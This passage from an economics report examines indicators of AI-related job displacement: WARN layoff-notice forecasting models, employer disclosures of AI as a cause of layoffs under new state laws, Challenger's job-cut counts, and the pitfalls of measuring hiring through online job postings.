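The model can also convert the factor back into a number of workers. For example, a state might have a typical monthly count of 1,000 workers, a standard deviation of 0.6 in logarithms and a loading of 0.8. If f is 1.5, the state's expected z is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and its implied count is 1,000 × e^(0.6 × 1.2), or about 2,050 workers. Adding up the implied counts across states gives a national series of WARN layoffs, which forecasts slightly better than the factor itself.

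The model is designed to give little weight to changes that occur in only one state. This helps with one-off events such as United Airlines' filings in 2003, because most of the resulting jump goes into e for Illinois. It would help less if AI displacement began in a few places, such as the software industry in California and Washington, since the model would treat much of the early rise as local noise. The loadings are also higher in states with more manufacturing, while many of the jobs that seem most exposed to AI are in offices.

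The first national test, in *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator*, had promising results, but it used factor values that no forecaster could have had at the time, because the model estimated each month's factor partly from later months. When the factor rose by one standard deviation, initial claims rose by about 14,000 the next month, at a time when they were about 200,000. Over the next three months, the average monthly change in the unemployment rate was 0.07 percentage points higher, and private employment growth was about 100,000 a month lower.

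### How closely the series follows actual layoffs

From December 2000 to December 2019, the national series had a correlation of 0.81 with JOLTS layoffs and discharges at establishments with at least 50 workers, and 0.38 with those at smaller establishments. Its correlation with the BLS count of claims from mass layoffs was 0.64. We would expect this pattern because the law covers large employers. The 0.81 slightly overstates the relationship, since both series drifted downward over the period and a shared trend produces some correlation by itself. These figures also compare the same months, so they show that notices track layoffs at large employers but not that notices come first.

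The best evidence that layoff notices move before other layoff data is from 2008. Notices rose sharply in October of that year, two months before JOLTS layoffs and three months before mass-layoff claims. They also peaked earlier, in December 2008, while mass-layoff claims peaked in May 2009.

The surge in layoff notices in October 2008 came most of a year after the recession began. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment had already risen from 4.7 percent in November 2007 to 6.1 percent in August 2008. The surge did precede the worst stretch, in which the rate climbed from 6.5 percent to 10 percent within a year. In March 2020, notices and layoffs jumped in the same month, so the notices gave no advance warning.

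Krolikowski and Lunsford also traced the effects of a rise in notices over time with a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each of several series from the last two months of all of them. Their five series are the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, the rate at which employed people lose or leave them, the unemployment rate, initial claims and notices. After a surprise rise in notices of one standard deviation, job separations and claims go up the next month. The unemployment rate is 0.59 percent higher after a year and 0.88 percent higher after three. These are percentages of the rate itself, so if unemployment starts at 4 percent, the increase after three years is less than 0.04 percentage points. The rate at which people find jobs does not respond in the short run, so a rise in notices is of little use for predicting hiring over that period.

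### Forecasting unemployment with past data

A pseudo real-time test makes forecasts as of a past date, using only data for periods that had ended by then. Krolikowski and Lunsford started in December 2007 and forecast the unemployment rate for each month from January 2008 to January 2009. They then moved forward one month at a time and repeated the exercise through the end of 2019, each time using the 11 years of data up to that point.

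They tried two methods, each with and without notices. One forecasts unemployment directly from the VAR. The other, which they treat as the standard to beat, comes from the economists Regis Barnichon and Christopher Nekarda and works from flows into and out of unemployment. If s is the monthly rate at which workers lose or leave jobs and g is the rate at which unemployed people find them, unemployment heads toward:

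s ÷ (s + g)

If employed people become unemployed at a rate of 0.02 a month and unemployed people find work at a rate of 0.40 a month, the unemployment rate settles at 4.8 percent. If the first rate rises to 0.022, the unemployment rate moves toward 5.2 percent, closing about a third of the remaining gap each month. Layoff notices can improve the forecast by giving an earlier sign that the first rate is rising.

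The table shows the typical size of the forecast errors in percentage points, and how much they changed when the researchers added layoff notices. The errors are measured by root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Months ahead | Flow model error | Change with notices | VAR error | Change with notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current month) | 0.17 | None | 0.16 | 1% larger |
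| 3 | 0.41 | 1% smaller** | 0.40 | 3% smaller*** |
| 6 | 0.70 | 3% smaller* | 0.69 | 4% smaller* |
| 9 | 1.03 | 5% smaller* | 1.01 | 6% smaller* |
| 12 | 1.33 | 5% smaller | 1.29 | 6% smaller |

*Statistically significant at the 10 percent level; \*\*at 5 percent; \*\*\*at 1 percent.*

Notices improve the forecasts, but only slightly. Six months ahead, they reduce the flow model's typical error from 0.70 percentage points to about 0.68. For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* shows that a monthly change in the unemployment rate has to reach 0.21 points to be statistically significant. Krolikowski and Lunsford acknowledge that many of the improvements are significant only at the 10 percent level, and that 12 years with one recession is a short test period. When they compared the VAR forecasts with the flow model, only one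 of 39 comparisons was statistically significant, and it was for a version without notices. The results do seem stable, since an earlier version of the paper that they presented in January 2021 had nearly the same numbers.

The test was also slightly easier than real forecasting because the researchers assumed that every state reported on time from 2008 to 2019. They didn't start saving notices as they appeared until March 2019, so they don't know which states were late before then.

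Notices help least in the first two months, when the layoffs they announce are due, because those layoffs are too few to move the national rate much. Krolikowski and Lunsford explain the later gains by how the other series keep affecting one another after notices rise, with separations going up first and job-finding weakening later.

For 2020 the researchers forecast only the current month, since they thought no model could have predicted the pandemic further ahead. Adding notices cut the flow model's error from 11.3 to 10.5 and the VAR's from 11.6 to 11.4. These figures are too large to be typical monthly errors in percentage points, because the unemployment rate was above 11 percent in only two months that year. The researchers probably added up the squared errors without dividing by the number of months. If so, the flow model's typical error fell from about 3.3 points to 3.0. The flow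 model's improvement is 7 percent either way, and it came in April, May and June, when the unemployment rate was changing fastest.

Notices may be better at forecasting employment than unemployment, as the state-level test also suggests. In *Advance Layoff Notices and Labor Market Forecasting*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2020) found that the factor substantially improved forecasts of manufacturing employment. In the 2024 journal version, they also report better forecasts of private employment.

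### Two warnings from 2025

The investment firm Apollo used the Cleveland Fed researchers' factor in *Unemployment Rate Expected to Move Higher*, writing that the recent rise in notices "points to an increase in the unemployment rate in June." Neither the forecast nor its chart, *WARN data points to a coming rise in unemployment*, gives a year, but June 2025 fits best because notices had been exceptionally high that May. Ferreira (2025), in *US Jobless Rate Unexpectedly Falls to 4.1% in June*, reported that the rate fell from 4.2 percent in June 2025, when markets had expected a rise to 4.3 percent.

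June was probably too soon, since most of the layoffs announced in May would have been due in July. The unemployment rate rose to 4.3 percent in July, 4.4 percent in September and 4.5 percent in November. How well this supports Apollo's prediction depends on the starting month. The 0.4-point increase from June to November is statistically significant. But the revised figure for May is 4.3 percent, and the 0.2-point increase from there to November could be sampling error.

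The second warning was the near-record count of 39,006 workers that Bloomberg Government reported for that October. Most of those layoffs would have been due around December, but unemployment fell to 4.4 percent that month and 4.3 percent in January. It was down to 4.1 percent in July 2026, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate (UNRATE)* (2026), and was the same in October. The number of people unemployed because they had lost a job or finished a temporary one fell by 329,000 between January and October 2026, a statistically significant drop. In Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), Ben Ayers, an economist at the insurer Nationwide, said that jobless claims had trended downward all year.

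Anyone who took the October count as a sign that unemployment would keep rising was therefore wrong, though the notices themselves may have been accurate. The American labor force has about 171 million people, so if all 39,006 workers in the notices had become unemployed on the same day, the unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.02 percentage points. A count that high is alarming only if many other employers are cutting jobs too, which they were in 2008 and 2020 but not in 2026.

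## What employers say about AI when they cut jobs

Federal WARN notices don't have to give a cause, so the October 2025 total of 39,006 workers doesn't show how many were losing their jobs to AI. New York has asked employers whether AI caused their layoffs since March 2025, and in the first year no employer reported one that it had. Since 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted the job cuts that companies publicly attribute to AI. By its count, these make up a fifth of the cuts announced nationally in 2026.

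### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that New York's layoff notices ask employers whether AI contributed to the job cuts. Clark and Foreman, in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, wrote that she wanted real data on how technology affects workers, but had not explained how employers should present the information or what the state would do with it. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) added that month that employers might not want to admit they had replaced workers with AI.

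New York's Department of Labor changed its layoff notice form in March. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), an employer marks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and must then name the technology. The magazine Entrepreneur describes the question as whether technology is a reason for the layoffs. With either wording, an employer could mark the box because of an AI system or a new conveyor belt, so the follow-up answer is needed to tell which.

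No employer marked the box in the first year. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed notices without marking it, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026), though all three have talked about adopting AI. National Law Review was still reporting no known notice with the box marked in May 2026. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated the finding in December, but only for the first year. An employer could have marked the box since then without attracting attention.

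Could the result be chance? The 750 notices aren't 750 independent answers, because the average employer filed more than four, so the 162 employers are the better sample. If each had the same independent chance p of marking the box, the probability that none of them would is:

(1 − p)^162

In Challenger's data, AI accounted for 4.7 percent of the job cuts announced from January to November 2025. If the same percentage of New York's employers had been willing to mark the AI box on the state's form, the chance that none would have marked it is less than one in 2,000. If only 1 percent had been willing, the chance is about 20 percent. The share of employers could easily be that low, because a few large companies can account for most of the jobs cut because of AI. New York's result is therefore strong evidence that very few employers will report AI on this form, but much weaker evidence about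 how many workers AI has displaced.

Some of the answers may also be accurate and still hide job losses from AI. The other reasons employers gave included economic conditions, bankruptcy, relocation and the end of a contract. If Larkfield had replaced an outside support agency with an AI system, the agency could truthfully have reported the end of a contract, because it had not automated any work itself.

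### What companies announce

Challenger adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reasons employers give. The figures come out quickly, with November's published on December 3 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Giella reports the AI totals.

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced job cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
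| Attributed to anything else | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% | |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled, partly because companies attributed more cuts to AI and partly because cuts for all other reasons halved. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have made up 12 percent of it. More than half of the fall in the total came from government employers, whose announced cuts dropped by 92 percent. The number of cuts attributed to AI is therefore a better signal than the share, which can rise when federal agencies cut fewer jobs.

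The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI is hard to use from month to month because it can change so sharply. It reached 20,992 in November 2026, or 28 percent of that month's cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That was more than 16 times October's figure, so October's can't have been much above 1,300, or 3 percent of October's cuts. A warning set at 10 percent would have gone off in November but not in October.

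A handful of companies probably caused the jump. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and the insurer Allstate is planning cuts as part of an AI efficiency program. Consumer products companies and insurers together announced 22,518 cuts that month, slightly more than the total attributed to AI. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. These figures suggest that Challenger counted all of Procter & Gamble's planned cuts in November, although the company will make them over about four years.

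Procter & Gamble's announcement is useful for early warning because it may precede some of the job losses by years. Unlike a WARN notice, it also covers jobs the company may eliminate through retirements and resignations. But a plan for 2030 can change, and November's figure of 20,992 is not a forecast of layoffs this winter.

### Why the two counts are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from timing. New York's count ended early in 2026, and about two-thirds of the job cuts that Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023 came in 2026. New York's first year should therefore be compared with a share of announced cuts closer to 5 percent than to 21 percent. Challenger's count is also national, while New York's includes only layoffs in the state that are large enough to require a notice. The companies that have blamed AI this year include Block, Snap and Atlassian, technology firms with their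 main American offices in California.

A New York notice concerns particular people whose jobs will end on a particular date, and the employer has to decide whether technology contributed to those dismissals. A public announcement can instead describe what a company hopes AI will do. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a memo that the company expected AI to reduce its corporate workforce as it became more efficient, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Amazon could have believed this and still had other reasons for the layoffs it reported in New York, so the memo doesn't prove that the notices were false.

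Employers can also attribute job cuts to AI when they are cutting staff to fund AI spending. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, attributed November's increase partly to companies "reorganizing around automation and AI". A company that dismisses recruiters to pay for computer chips fits that description, even though no AI system has taken over the recruiters' work. Those dismissals wouldn't meet the definition of displacement used here, and the company could reasonably leave the automation box on New York's layoff notice form blank.

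### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to credit AI

New York added the checkbox to its WARN form without amending the WARN statute. As a result, National Law Review notes, employers may not know whether an answer is mandatory, what "technological innovation or automation" includes, or whether technology has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer and the chief executive of Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." An employer also gains nothing by marking the box, and doing so leads to another question.

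Employers also worry about their reputations. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of a company that sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg that naming AI as a cause on New York's WARN form carried a "real reputational risk" (reprinted in Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). This worry predates the form. In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technologies, including AI, had partly made possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A UPS spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers and denied that executives had explicitly connected it to the layoffs (Fortune, 2024).

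Investors give companies an incentive to overstate AI's role in layoffs. In a January 2026 briefing, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that some companies "dress up layoffs as a good news story", because crediting AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or past over-hiring. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarized the firm's evidence. In the first 11 months of 2025, companies attributed nearly 55,000 cuts to AI and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. Oxford Economics put the AI share at 4.5 percent of the total. By comparison, between 1.5 and 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in any month. The firm also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and that it generally wasn't.

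This evidence supports the briefing's broader conclusion that AI was not yet replacing workers on a significant scale, but it is much weaker evidence that companies were lying. Productivity growth could be slow even if every one of them was telling the truth. If AI had taken over the work of all 55,000 people with no loss of output, output per worker would have risen by only about 0.03 percent, because roughly 164 million Americans are employed. That is far too little to notice in productivity statistics. The effect of the 142,393 cuts of 2026, about 0.09 percent of employment, would also be too small to detect.

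Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that if you read past the headline, companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work. He also cited research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share prices and never carried out. A few decades ago, he said, investors noticed, and the market stopped rewarding the announcements. If investors stop rewarding AI layoffs too, companies may stop citing AI even while they are using it to replace people. Challenger's count would then fall for reasons unrelated to displacement, and a warning level chosen in 2026 would no longer indicate the same amount of job loss.

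Oxford Economics wrote when AI's share was below 5 percent, and some later statements are harder to dismiss. Oracle let go of about 21,000 employees worldwide in a year, and Tech.co quotes its annual report as saying that deploying AI had already led to workforce reductions. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in an annual report, and Oracle was describing something that had already happened, which answers Cappelli's objection. But we can't tell from this statement how many of the 21,000 jobs AI replaced. Andy Challenger pointed to another change in November, when the companies citing AI included consumer products makers and insurers, and tied it to long-term plans for how work gets done. This is weaker evidence than Oracle's because a company can plan to automate work without having done so.

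New York's count of zero is a safe but useless minimum for the number of jobs lost to AI. The true number could exceed Challenger's count, which omits companies that replace people with AI without saying so and companies that stop filling vacancies without announcing it.

### The new disclosure rules

Several legislatures now want to require employers to say whether layoffs are related to AI. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, requires WARN notices to address whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological changes, according to Giella. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, adds a longer set of questions to the state's own layoff notices. The full text is in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026).

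New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it on August 27, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's December review of state rules doesn't mention the bill. A separate New York bill, S8928, would add an AI question to the WARN statute itself. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026.

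| Rule | Who must answer | Link to AI | Penalty | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Act 26-15 (in force) | Employers filing WARN notices | "Connected to" AI or other technological change | None reported | None reported |
| California SB 951 (signed) | Sites with 75 or more workers that close, relocate or lay off at least 50 | "In whole or in substantial part" | Up to $500 a day for failing to give notice | Summaries of notices and a quarterly statewide summary |
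| New York AI Labor Information Act (passed, unsigned in August) | Public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | "Because of AI" | None reported | Annual report by sector, region and business size |
| New York S8928 (introduced) | Employers filing state WARN notices | "In whole or in part" | None specific to the AI statement | Quarterly summaries |
| Federal Clarity Act (introduced) | Companies and federal agencies | "AI-related" | None reported | A public report |

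The start date of California's SB 951 is uncertain. Giella gives July 2027, but the bill's text sets no start date, and California laws without one normally take effect the following January 1. Giella may have given the date for SB 947, a law Newsom signed the same day that limits the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). A forecaster using the wrong date could misjudge the timing of California's first quarterly summary by six months.

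What the data show depends on how the law defines cause. Suppose Larkfield also lost its largest client and would have made 60 of its 90 dismissals even without the AI system. Under the June draft of SB 951, which Thomson Reuters (2026) analyzed, Larkfield would not have had to give an AI notice, because the draft covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or other automation. The final law covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part", but it doesn't define "substantial", and Larkfield's lawyers could argue that 30 of 90 dismissals isn't enough. Under S8928, set out in New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026), the layoffs would count if AI caused any part of them. Larkfield would also have to estimate the percentage of affected positions, if it knew.

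A count of the layoffs due to AI is much more useful than a yes or no. If Larkfield could only mark a box, the record would attribute either all 90 dismissals to AI or none, and both would be wrong. California's employers will have to report how many layoffs are substantially due to automation, in which occupations and at which locations. Their notices must also be labeled as technology displacement notices and list the type of system and the job functions it will perform. Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast similarly advised employers to name the work that AI changes, in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). An analyst can check a claim about specific work against the company's later job postings, which isn't possible with a marked box.

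California's law will also cover layoffs that don't require federal notice, because the state has no one-third rule. Tarnbrook dismissed 450 people, or 32 percent of its staff, which required no federal notice but would require notice in California. If Connecticut's question applies only to notices required by federal law, Tarnbrook would not have to answer it there.

Among the state rules, only New York's AI Labor Information Act would require employers to count vacancies they chose not to refill because of AI, including Larkfield's 24. The federal Clarity Act would also collect data on changes in hiring, according to Representative Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor whom Giella quotes. In California, the version of SB 951 that the state's Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) considered in April would have required notice to the government about disruptions to hiring.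 Later drafts required the notice when an employer stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final law instead requires a single report to the legislature by January 1, 2028, which may recommend such a notice.

The penalties give employers little reason to answer carefully. The law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that SB 951 leaves the existing penalties unchanged. At $500 a day, 60 days without a notice would cost Larkfield at most $30,000 in civil penalties. An employer that files on time but doesn't mention AI might argue that it has given notice and owes nothing. The law requires the state's Employment Development Department to publish what employers report, but doesn't require it to check those reports. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor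 signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

Larger penalties could make the data less reliable. National Law Review describes another New York proposal, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations and the possible loss of state grants for five years. It would also entitle workers displaced by technology to a 90-day transition with continued work, equivalent pay or retraining. Employers would owe those benefits only if they blamed AI, so Larkfield, which could truthfully blame either AI or a lost client, would have a strong financial reason to blame the lost client.

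None of the published summaries would give much warning. If Larkfield were in California and the new rules already applied, its August 3 notice would go into a summary for July through September, which the state could not complete until two days before the layoffs. Anyone who wanted earlier warning would have to read the individual notices or the department's regular listings. New York's annual report would be the only one of the state publications to count Larkfield's unfilled vacancies, but it could come out more than a year after the first vacancy.

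## Turning job postings into a measure of hiring

Job postings could reveal Larkfield's unfilled vacancies within weeks. But an analyst can notice missing postings only by comparing counts over time, and those counts depend on how a company collects and cleans the data.

### From advertisement to count

Indeed counts the postings on its own site, while Lightcast gathers them from across the web. According to *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, Lightcast has collected advertisements from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites. Advertisements on sites it visits daily reach the data within 36 hours, but a few arrive up to 14 days late. Lightcast's sources include Indeed, according to *Lighcast Postings (US)*, so a fall in both series is weaker confirmation than a fall in two independent series would be.

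Lightcast next removes duplicates, which make up as much as 80 percent of the advertisements it collects. Its programs skip any advertisement they have already collected from the same site. Lightcast then compares each advertisement's job title, employer and location with those on other sites, and counts matches within 60 days as one posting. Small errors in removing duplicates have large effects on the count. If Lightcast collected 100 advertisements and removed 78 duplicates instead of 80, it would count 22 postings instead of 20, or 10 percent more.

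This step can also remove real vacancies. Lightcast says it would count six postings if an employer posted the same advertisement every day for a year on different sites. Larkfield's 24 vacancies were for the same job at the same address, so they might also have counted as six if the firm had advertised them on various sites over the year.

Lightcast then assigns each posting an occupation. It tries hand-written rules first and uses a machine learning model if none of them fits. Lightcast had estimated that an older classifier was over 80 percent accurate. When it replaced that classifier in April 2024, Lightcast told customers in its *HWOL Changelog* to expect shifts across occupations. It assigns industry by employer and gives each company only one, so a retailer's advertisement for a programmer counts as retail.

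Finally, the analyst chooses between counting new postings and counting all open ones. Indeed publishes both, and Indeed Hiring Lab defines a new posting as one that has been on the site for seven days or fewer. New postings are the better choice for an early warning because they fall faster when employers cut back. Suppose employers place 1,000 postings a week and leave each one up for six weeks, so that 6,000 are open at any time. If they then place only 500 a week, new postings fall by 50 percent in the first week, but open postings fall by only 8 percent, to 5,500.

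The number of open postings also depends on how long each advertisement is counted. Lightcast stops counting an advertisement when its page disappears or after 120 days, whichever comes first. An earlier version of Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* gave a limit of 60 days for a single advertisement. If employers placed 100 advertisements a day and left each up for 100 days, there would be 6,000 open postings under the old limit and 10,000 under the new one, with no change in hiring.

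Lightcast and Indeed both revise their past data when they change their methods. Every four weeks, Lightcast reclassifies all the postings it has collected. Indeed revised its past figures after changing its method in January 2021, December 2022 and November 2024. These revisions keep each series consistent, but anyone running a pseudo real-time test needs saved copies of the data as it stood at the time.

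### Listings without jobs and jobs without listings

Lightcast calls postings a measure of "recruitment marketing" and warns that they are not the same as vacancies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines openings more strictly in JOLTS, its survey of employers. It counts an opening only if a specific position exists, the job could start within 30 days and the employer is recruiting from outside.

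One advertisement can cover several openings, and many jobs are never advertised. *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data* (Cajner and Ratner, 2016) cites a finding that 42 percent of hiring takes place at establishments that reported no vacancy at the start of the month. Some of those employers will have opened and filled a job within a few weeks, and others may have hired someone they already knew.

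Other listings have no job behind them. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, used about 269,000 interview reviews from the job site Glassdoor to estimate that up to 21 percent of advertisements may be such "ghost jobs". ChatGPT labeled some of the reviews, and Ng used the labels to train a smaller language model to classify the rest. One example review describes a three-month wait and an interview with no questions about the applicant's ability, which could indicate a ghost job or a badly run personnel department. Nobody checked whether the employers filled the jobs, and the 21 percent is a share of reviews, so it leaves out listings that never led to an interview.

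Other estimates of ghost jobs measure different things. The hiring software company Greenhouse found that employers never fill 18 to 22 percent of postings in a quarter, according to JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* (2026). But some employers may have tried and failed to fill the job. Others may have filled it and forgotten to take down the advertisement, which a commentator quoted by SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, suspects is a main cause. Clarify Capital's *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* flags any listing that has been open for 30 days, which would include a genuine advertisement for a job that takes five weeks to fill. Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 40 percent of employers admitted advertising at least one job they didn't intend to fill, but the share of advertisements that fit this description could be far lower.

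The claim that one in three listings leads nowhere is mistaken. MyPerfectResume's *The Ghost Job Economy* took the 7.437 million openings in JOLTS for June 2025, subtracted the month's 5.204 million hires and concluded that 2.233 million jobs never materialized. But JOLTS counts openings on one day at the end of the month and hires over the whole month. A job that opens on the 3rd and is filled by the 20th adds a hire but no opening. *Ghost Jobs* (O'Bannon, 2025) reports that hires match or exceed openings in construction and hospitality. For those industries, this method would give zero or a negative number of ghost jobs.

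In June 2026 Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, called the figure of 2.2 million a month "staggering" in a letter asking the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) whether ghost jobs distort JOLTS. In August the BLS published a check of 91,809 survey reports from 2021 and 2022, and found only 69 that had probably counted the same openings at more than one site. This is good evidence against double counting, but it doesn't answer Gallego's question, because an employer could report an opening once and still not intend to fill it. The BLS thinks its definition of an opening excludes most of these cases, but Ng objects that nobody can verify the definition's requirement that a job "could" start within 30 days.

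When postings are used as an early warning, the share that are ghost jobs matters less than whether that share is changing. If 20 of every 100 postings are always ghosts, a 10 percent fall in real openings still appears as a 10 percent fall in postings. But if the share rises from 20 to 30 percent while total postings stay at 100, real openings fall by 12.5 percent and the index doesn't change. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) found that hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023, which gives some reason to worry that the share is rising.

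Postings also match official vacancies considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. The OECD paper *How well do online job postings match national sources* found this by comparing Lightcast's data with official figures in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. This makes displacement harder to detect, because it should differ more between occupations than between regions. JOLTS is of little help because it doesn't record occupations.

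Even the national totals for job postings and job openings can move in opposite directions. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, plot 188 million American postings from Lightcast, and the number of postings begins to recover in early 2024. But JOLTS openings fell by 13 percent from January to December that year.

### When the source changes and demand doesn't

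Adding a website to the sources can raise the count of postings even if employers aren't advertising more jobs. In June and July 2025 Lightcast's American totals rose partly because it had started collecting from diversityjobs.com again and had added several specialist boards. Applying such a change to past years can still distort the trend. When Lightcast added national-level postings to one of its products in February 2025, Austria's count rose by 63 percent for 2021 but only 28 percent for 2024, according to Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst*. If the old series had been flat between those years, the new one would show a 21 percent fall. Revisions to the American data can be much smaller. A new method of removing duplicates, introduced in November 2023, changed annual totals by at most 1.2 percent.

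The number of job postings also depends on the price of advertising. Between 2012 and 2015 the classifieds site Craigslist began charging $25 for job advertisements in dozens of American cities where they had been free. Cajner and Ratner, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared groups of cities before and after the change with cities where the price stayed the same. They estimated that by the end of 2015 the price increases had lowered the Conference Board's national count of online advertisements by 12 percent, and its count of new ones, which give an earlier signal, by 22 percent. Over those three years JOLTS openings rose by 48 percent while an adjusted index of online advertisements rose by only 4 percent, and Craigslist's price increases explained about a quarter of the gap.

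This nearly caused a false alarm about automation. By autumn 2016 online job advertisements had fallen by 15 percent in a year, at a time when people worried that machines were taking jobs. In *Labor Economists Scratch Their Heads At The Curious Case of Craigslist*, Sotherland and Hershbein (2016) pointed out that employers had added jobs for 79 months in a row and that demand for workers might be strengthening.

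AI can cause the opposite error by making job advertisements easier to write. In the summer of 2023, Wiles and Horton (2024, *More, but Worse*) ran an experiment with 181,962 new employers on an online marketplace for freelance work. They offered a randomly chosen group a first draft written by AI, and three-quarters of the job posts in that group started from one. Employers in the group were 20 percent more likely to post a job, but those who posted were 18 percent less likely to hire anyone. The two effects roughly cancel out (1.20 × 0.82 ≈ 0.98), and the group made no more hires overall.

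The posts were also more alike and less specific. In an updated summary, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) put the increase in posting at 19 percent and estimate that the time job seekers wasted on each post far outweighed what it saved the employer. Vague advertisements are also a problem for analysts, who rely on the text to work out what a job involves.

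If AI drafting had the same effect everywhere, a 10 percent fall in hiring would appear as an 8 percent rise in postings. The real effect is probably much smaller. Only 25 percent of first-time employers on the platform finished a post they had started, so help with drafting could raise that share a lot. Among employers who had posted before, 92 percent already finished, so it could raise their share by less than a tenth, although it might also lead them to start more posts. AI also doesn't always make advertisements vaguer. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, found that Chinese companies with more AI patents described their jobs more precisely and consistently. But their data end in 2022, and patents measure a company's technical ability, not whether it uses a chatbot to write its advertisements.

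### Correcting a 20 percent fall

Suppose a seasonally adjusted series shows 10,000 postings for customer support workers in March 2025 and 8,000 in March 2026. Before calling this displacement, an analyst should compare it with the rest of the market:

specific change = (support postings now ÷ support postings then) ÷ (other postings now ÷ other postings then) − 1

Postings for all other occupations fell from 500,000 to 450,000, or 10 percent. If support postings had fallen at the same rate, there would have been 9,000 of them, so the fall specific to support is 11.1 percent.

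The analyst then discovers that 500 of the support postings in March 2025 were duplicates from a job board that the data company has since cleaned up. The true starting count was 9,500, so the specific fall shrinks to 6.4 percent.

March 2025 was also an unusual month, because a new call center was hiring. Over the 12 months to March 2025, support averaged 9,000 postings without duplicates and other occupations averaged 495,000. With those averages as the baseline, support postings are only 2.2 percent below where they would be if they had changed at the same rate as postings for other occupations.

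| Corrections made | Starting count | Expected in March 2026 | Actual | Specific fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 20.0% |
| Market-wide fall | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 11.1% |
| Market and duplicates | 9,500 | 8,550 | 8,000 | 6.4% |
| Market, duplicates and base month | 9,000 | 8,182 | 8,000 | 2.2% |

After the corrections, 182 of the 2,000 postings in the headline fall are left to explain. The corrections could instead have made the fall larger, for example if the duplicates had been in the latest month. The first correction assumes that AI had no effect on other occupations. If AI led employers to advertise for fewer programmers and accountants, dividing by the market would remove part of the displacement the analyst is looking for.

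The measured drop in job openings depends heavily on the base month. JOLTS openings in December 2025 were 6 percent below their level in February 2020, 38 percent below November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 47 percent below their March 2022 peak. Measuring from ChatGPT's release therefore means starting near the top of a hiring boom. Indeed's index stood at 100.2 in June 2026, almost exactly its level before the pandemic but 38 percent below March 2022, according to American Default's *Indeed Job Postings Index (US)*.

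### How far postings run ahead of hires

Economists often describe hiring with a matching function:

hires = A × (vacancies)ᵃ × (unemployed people)¹⁻ᵃ

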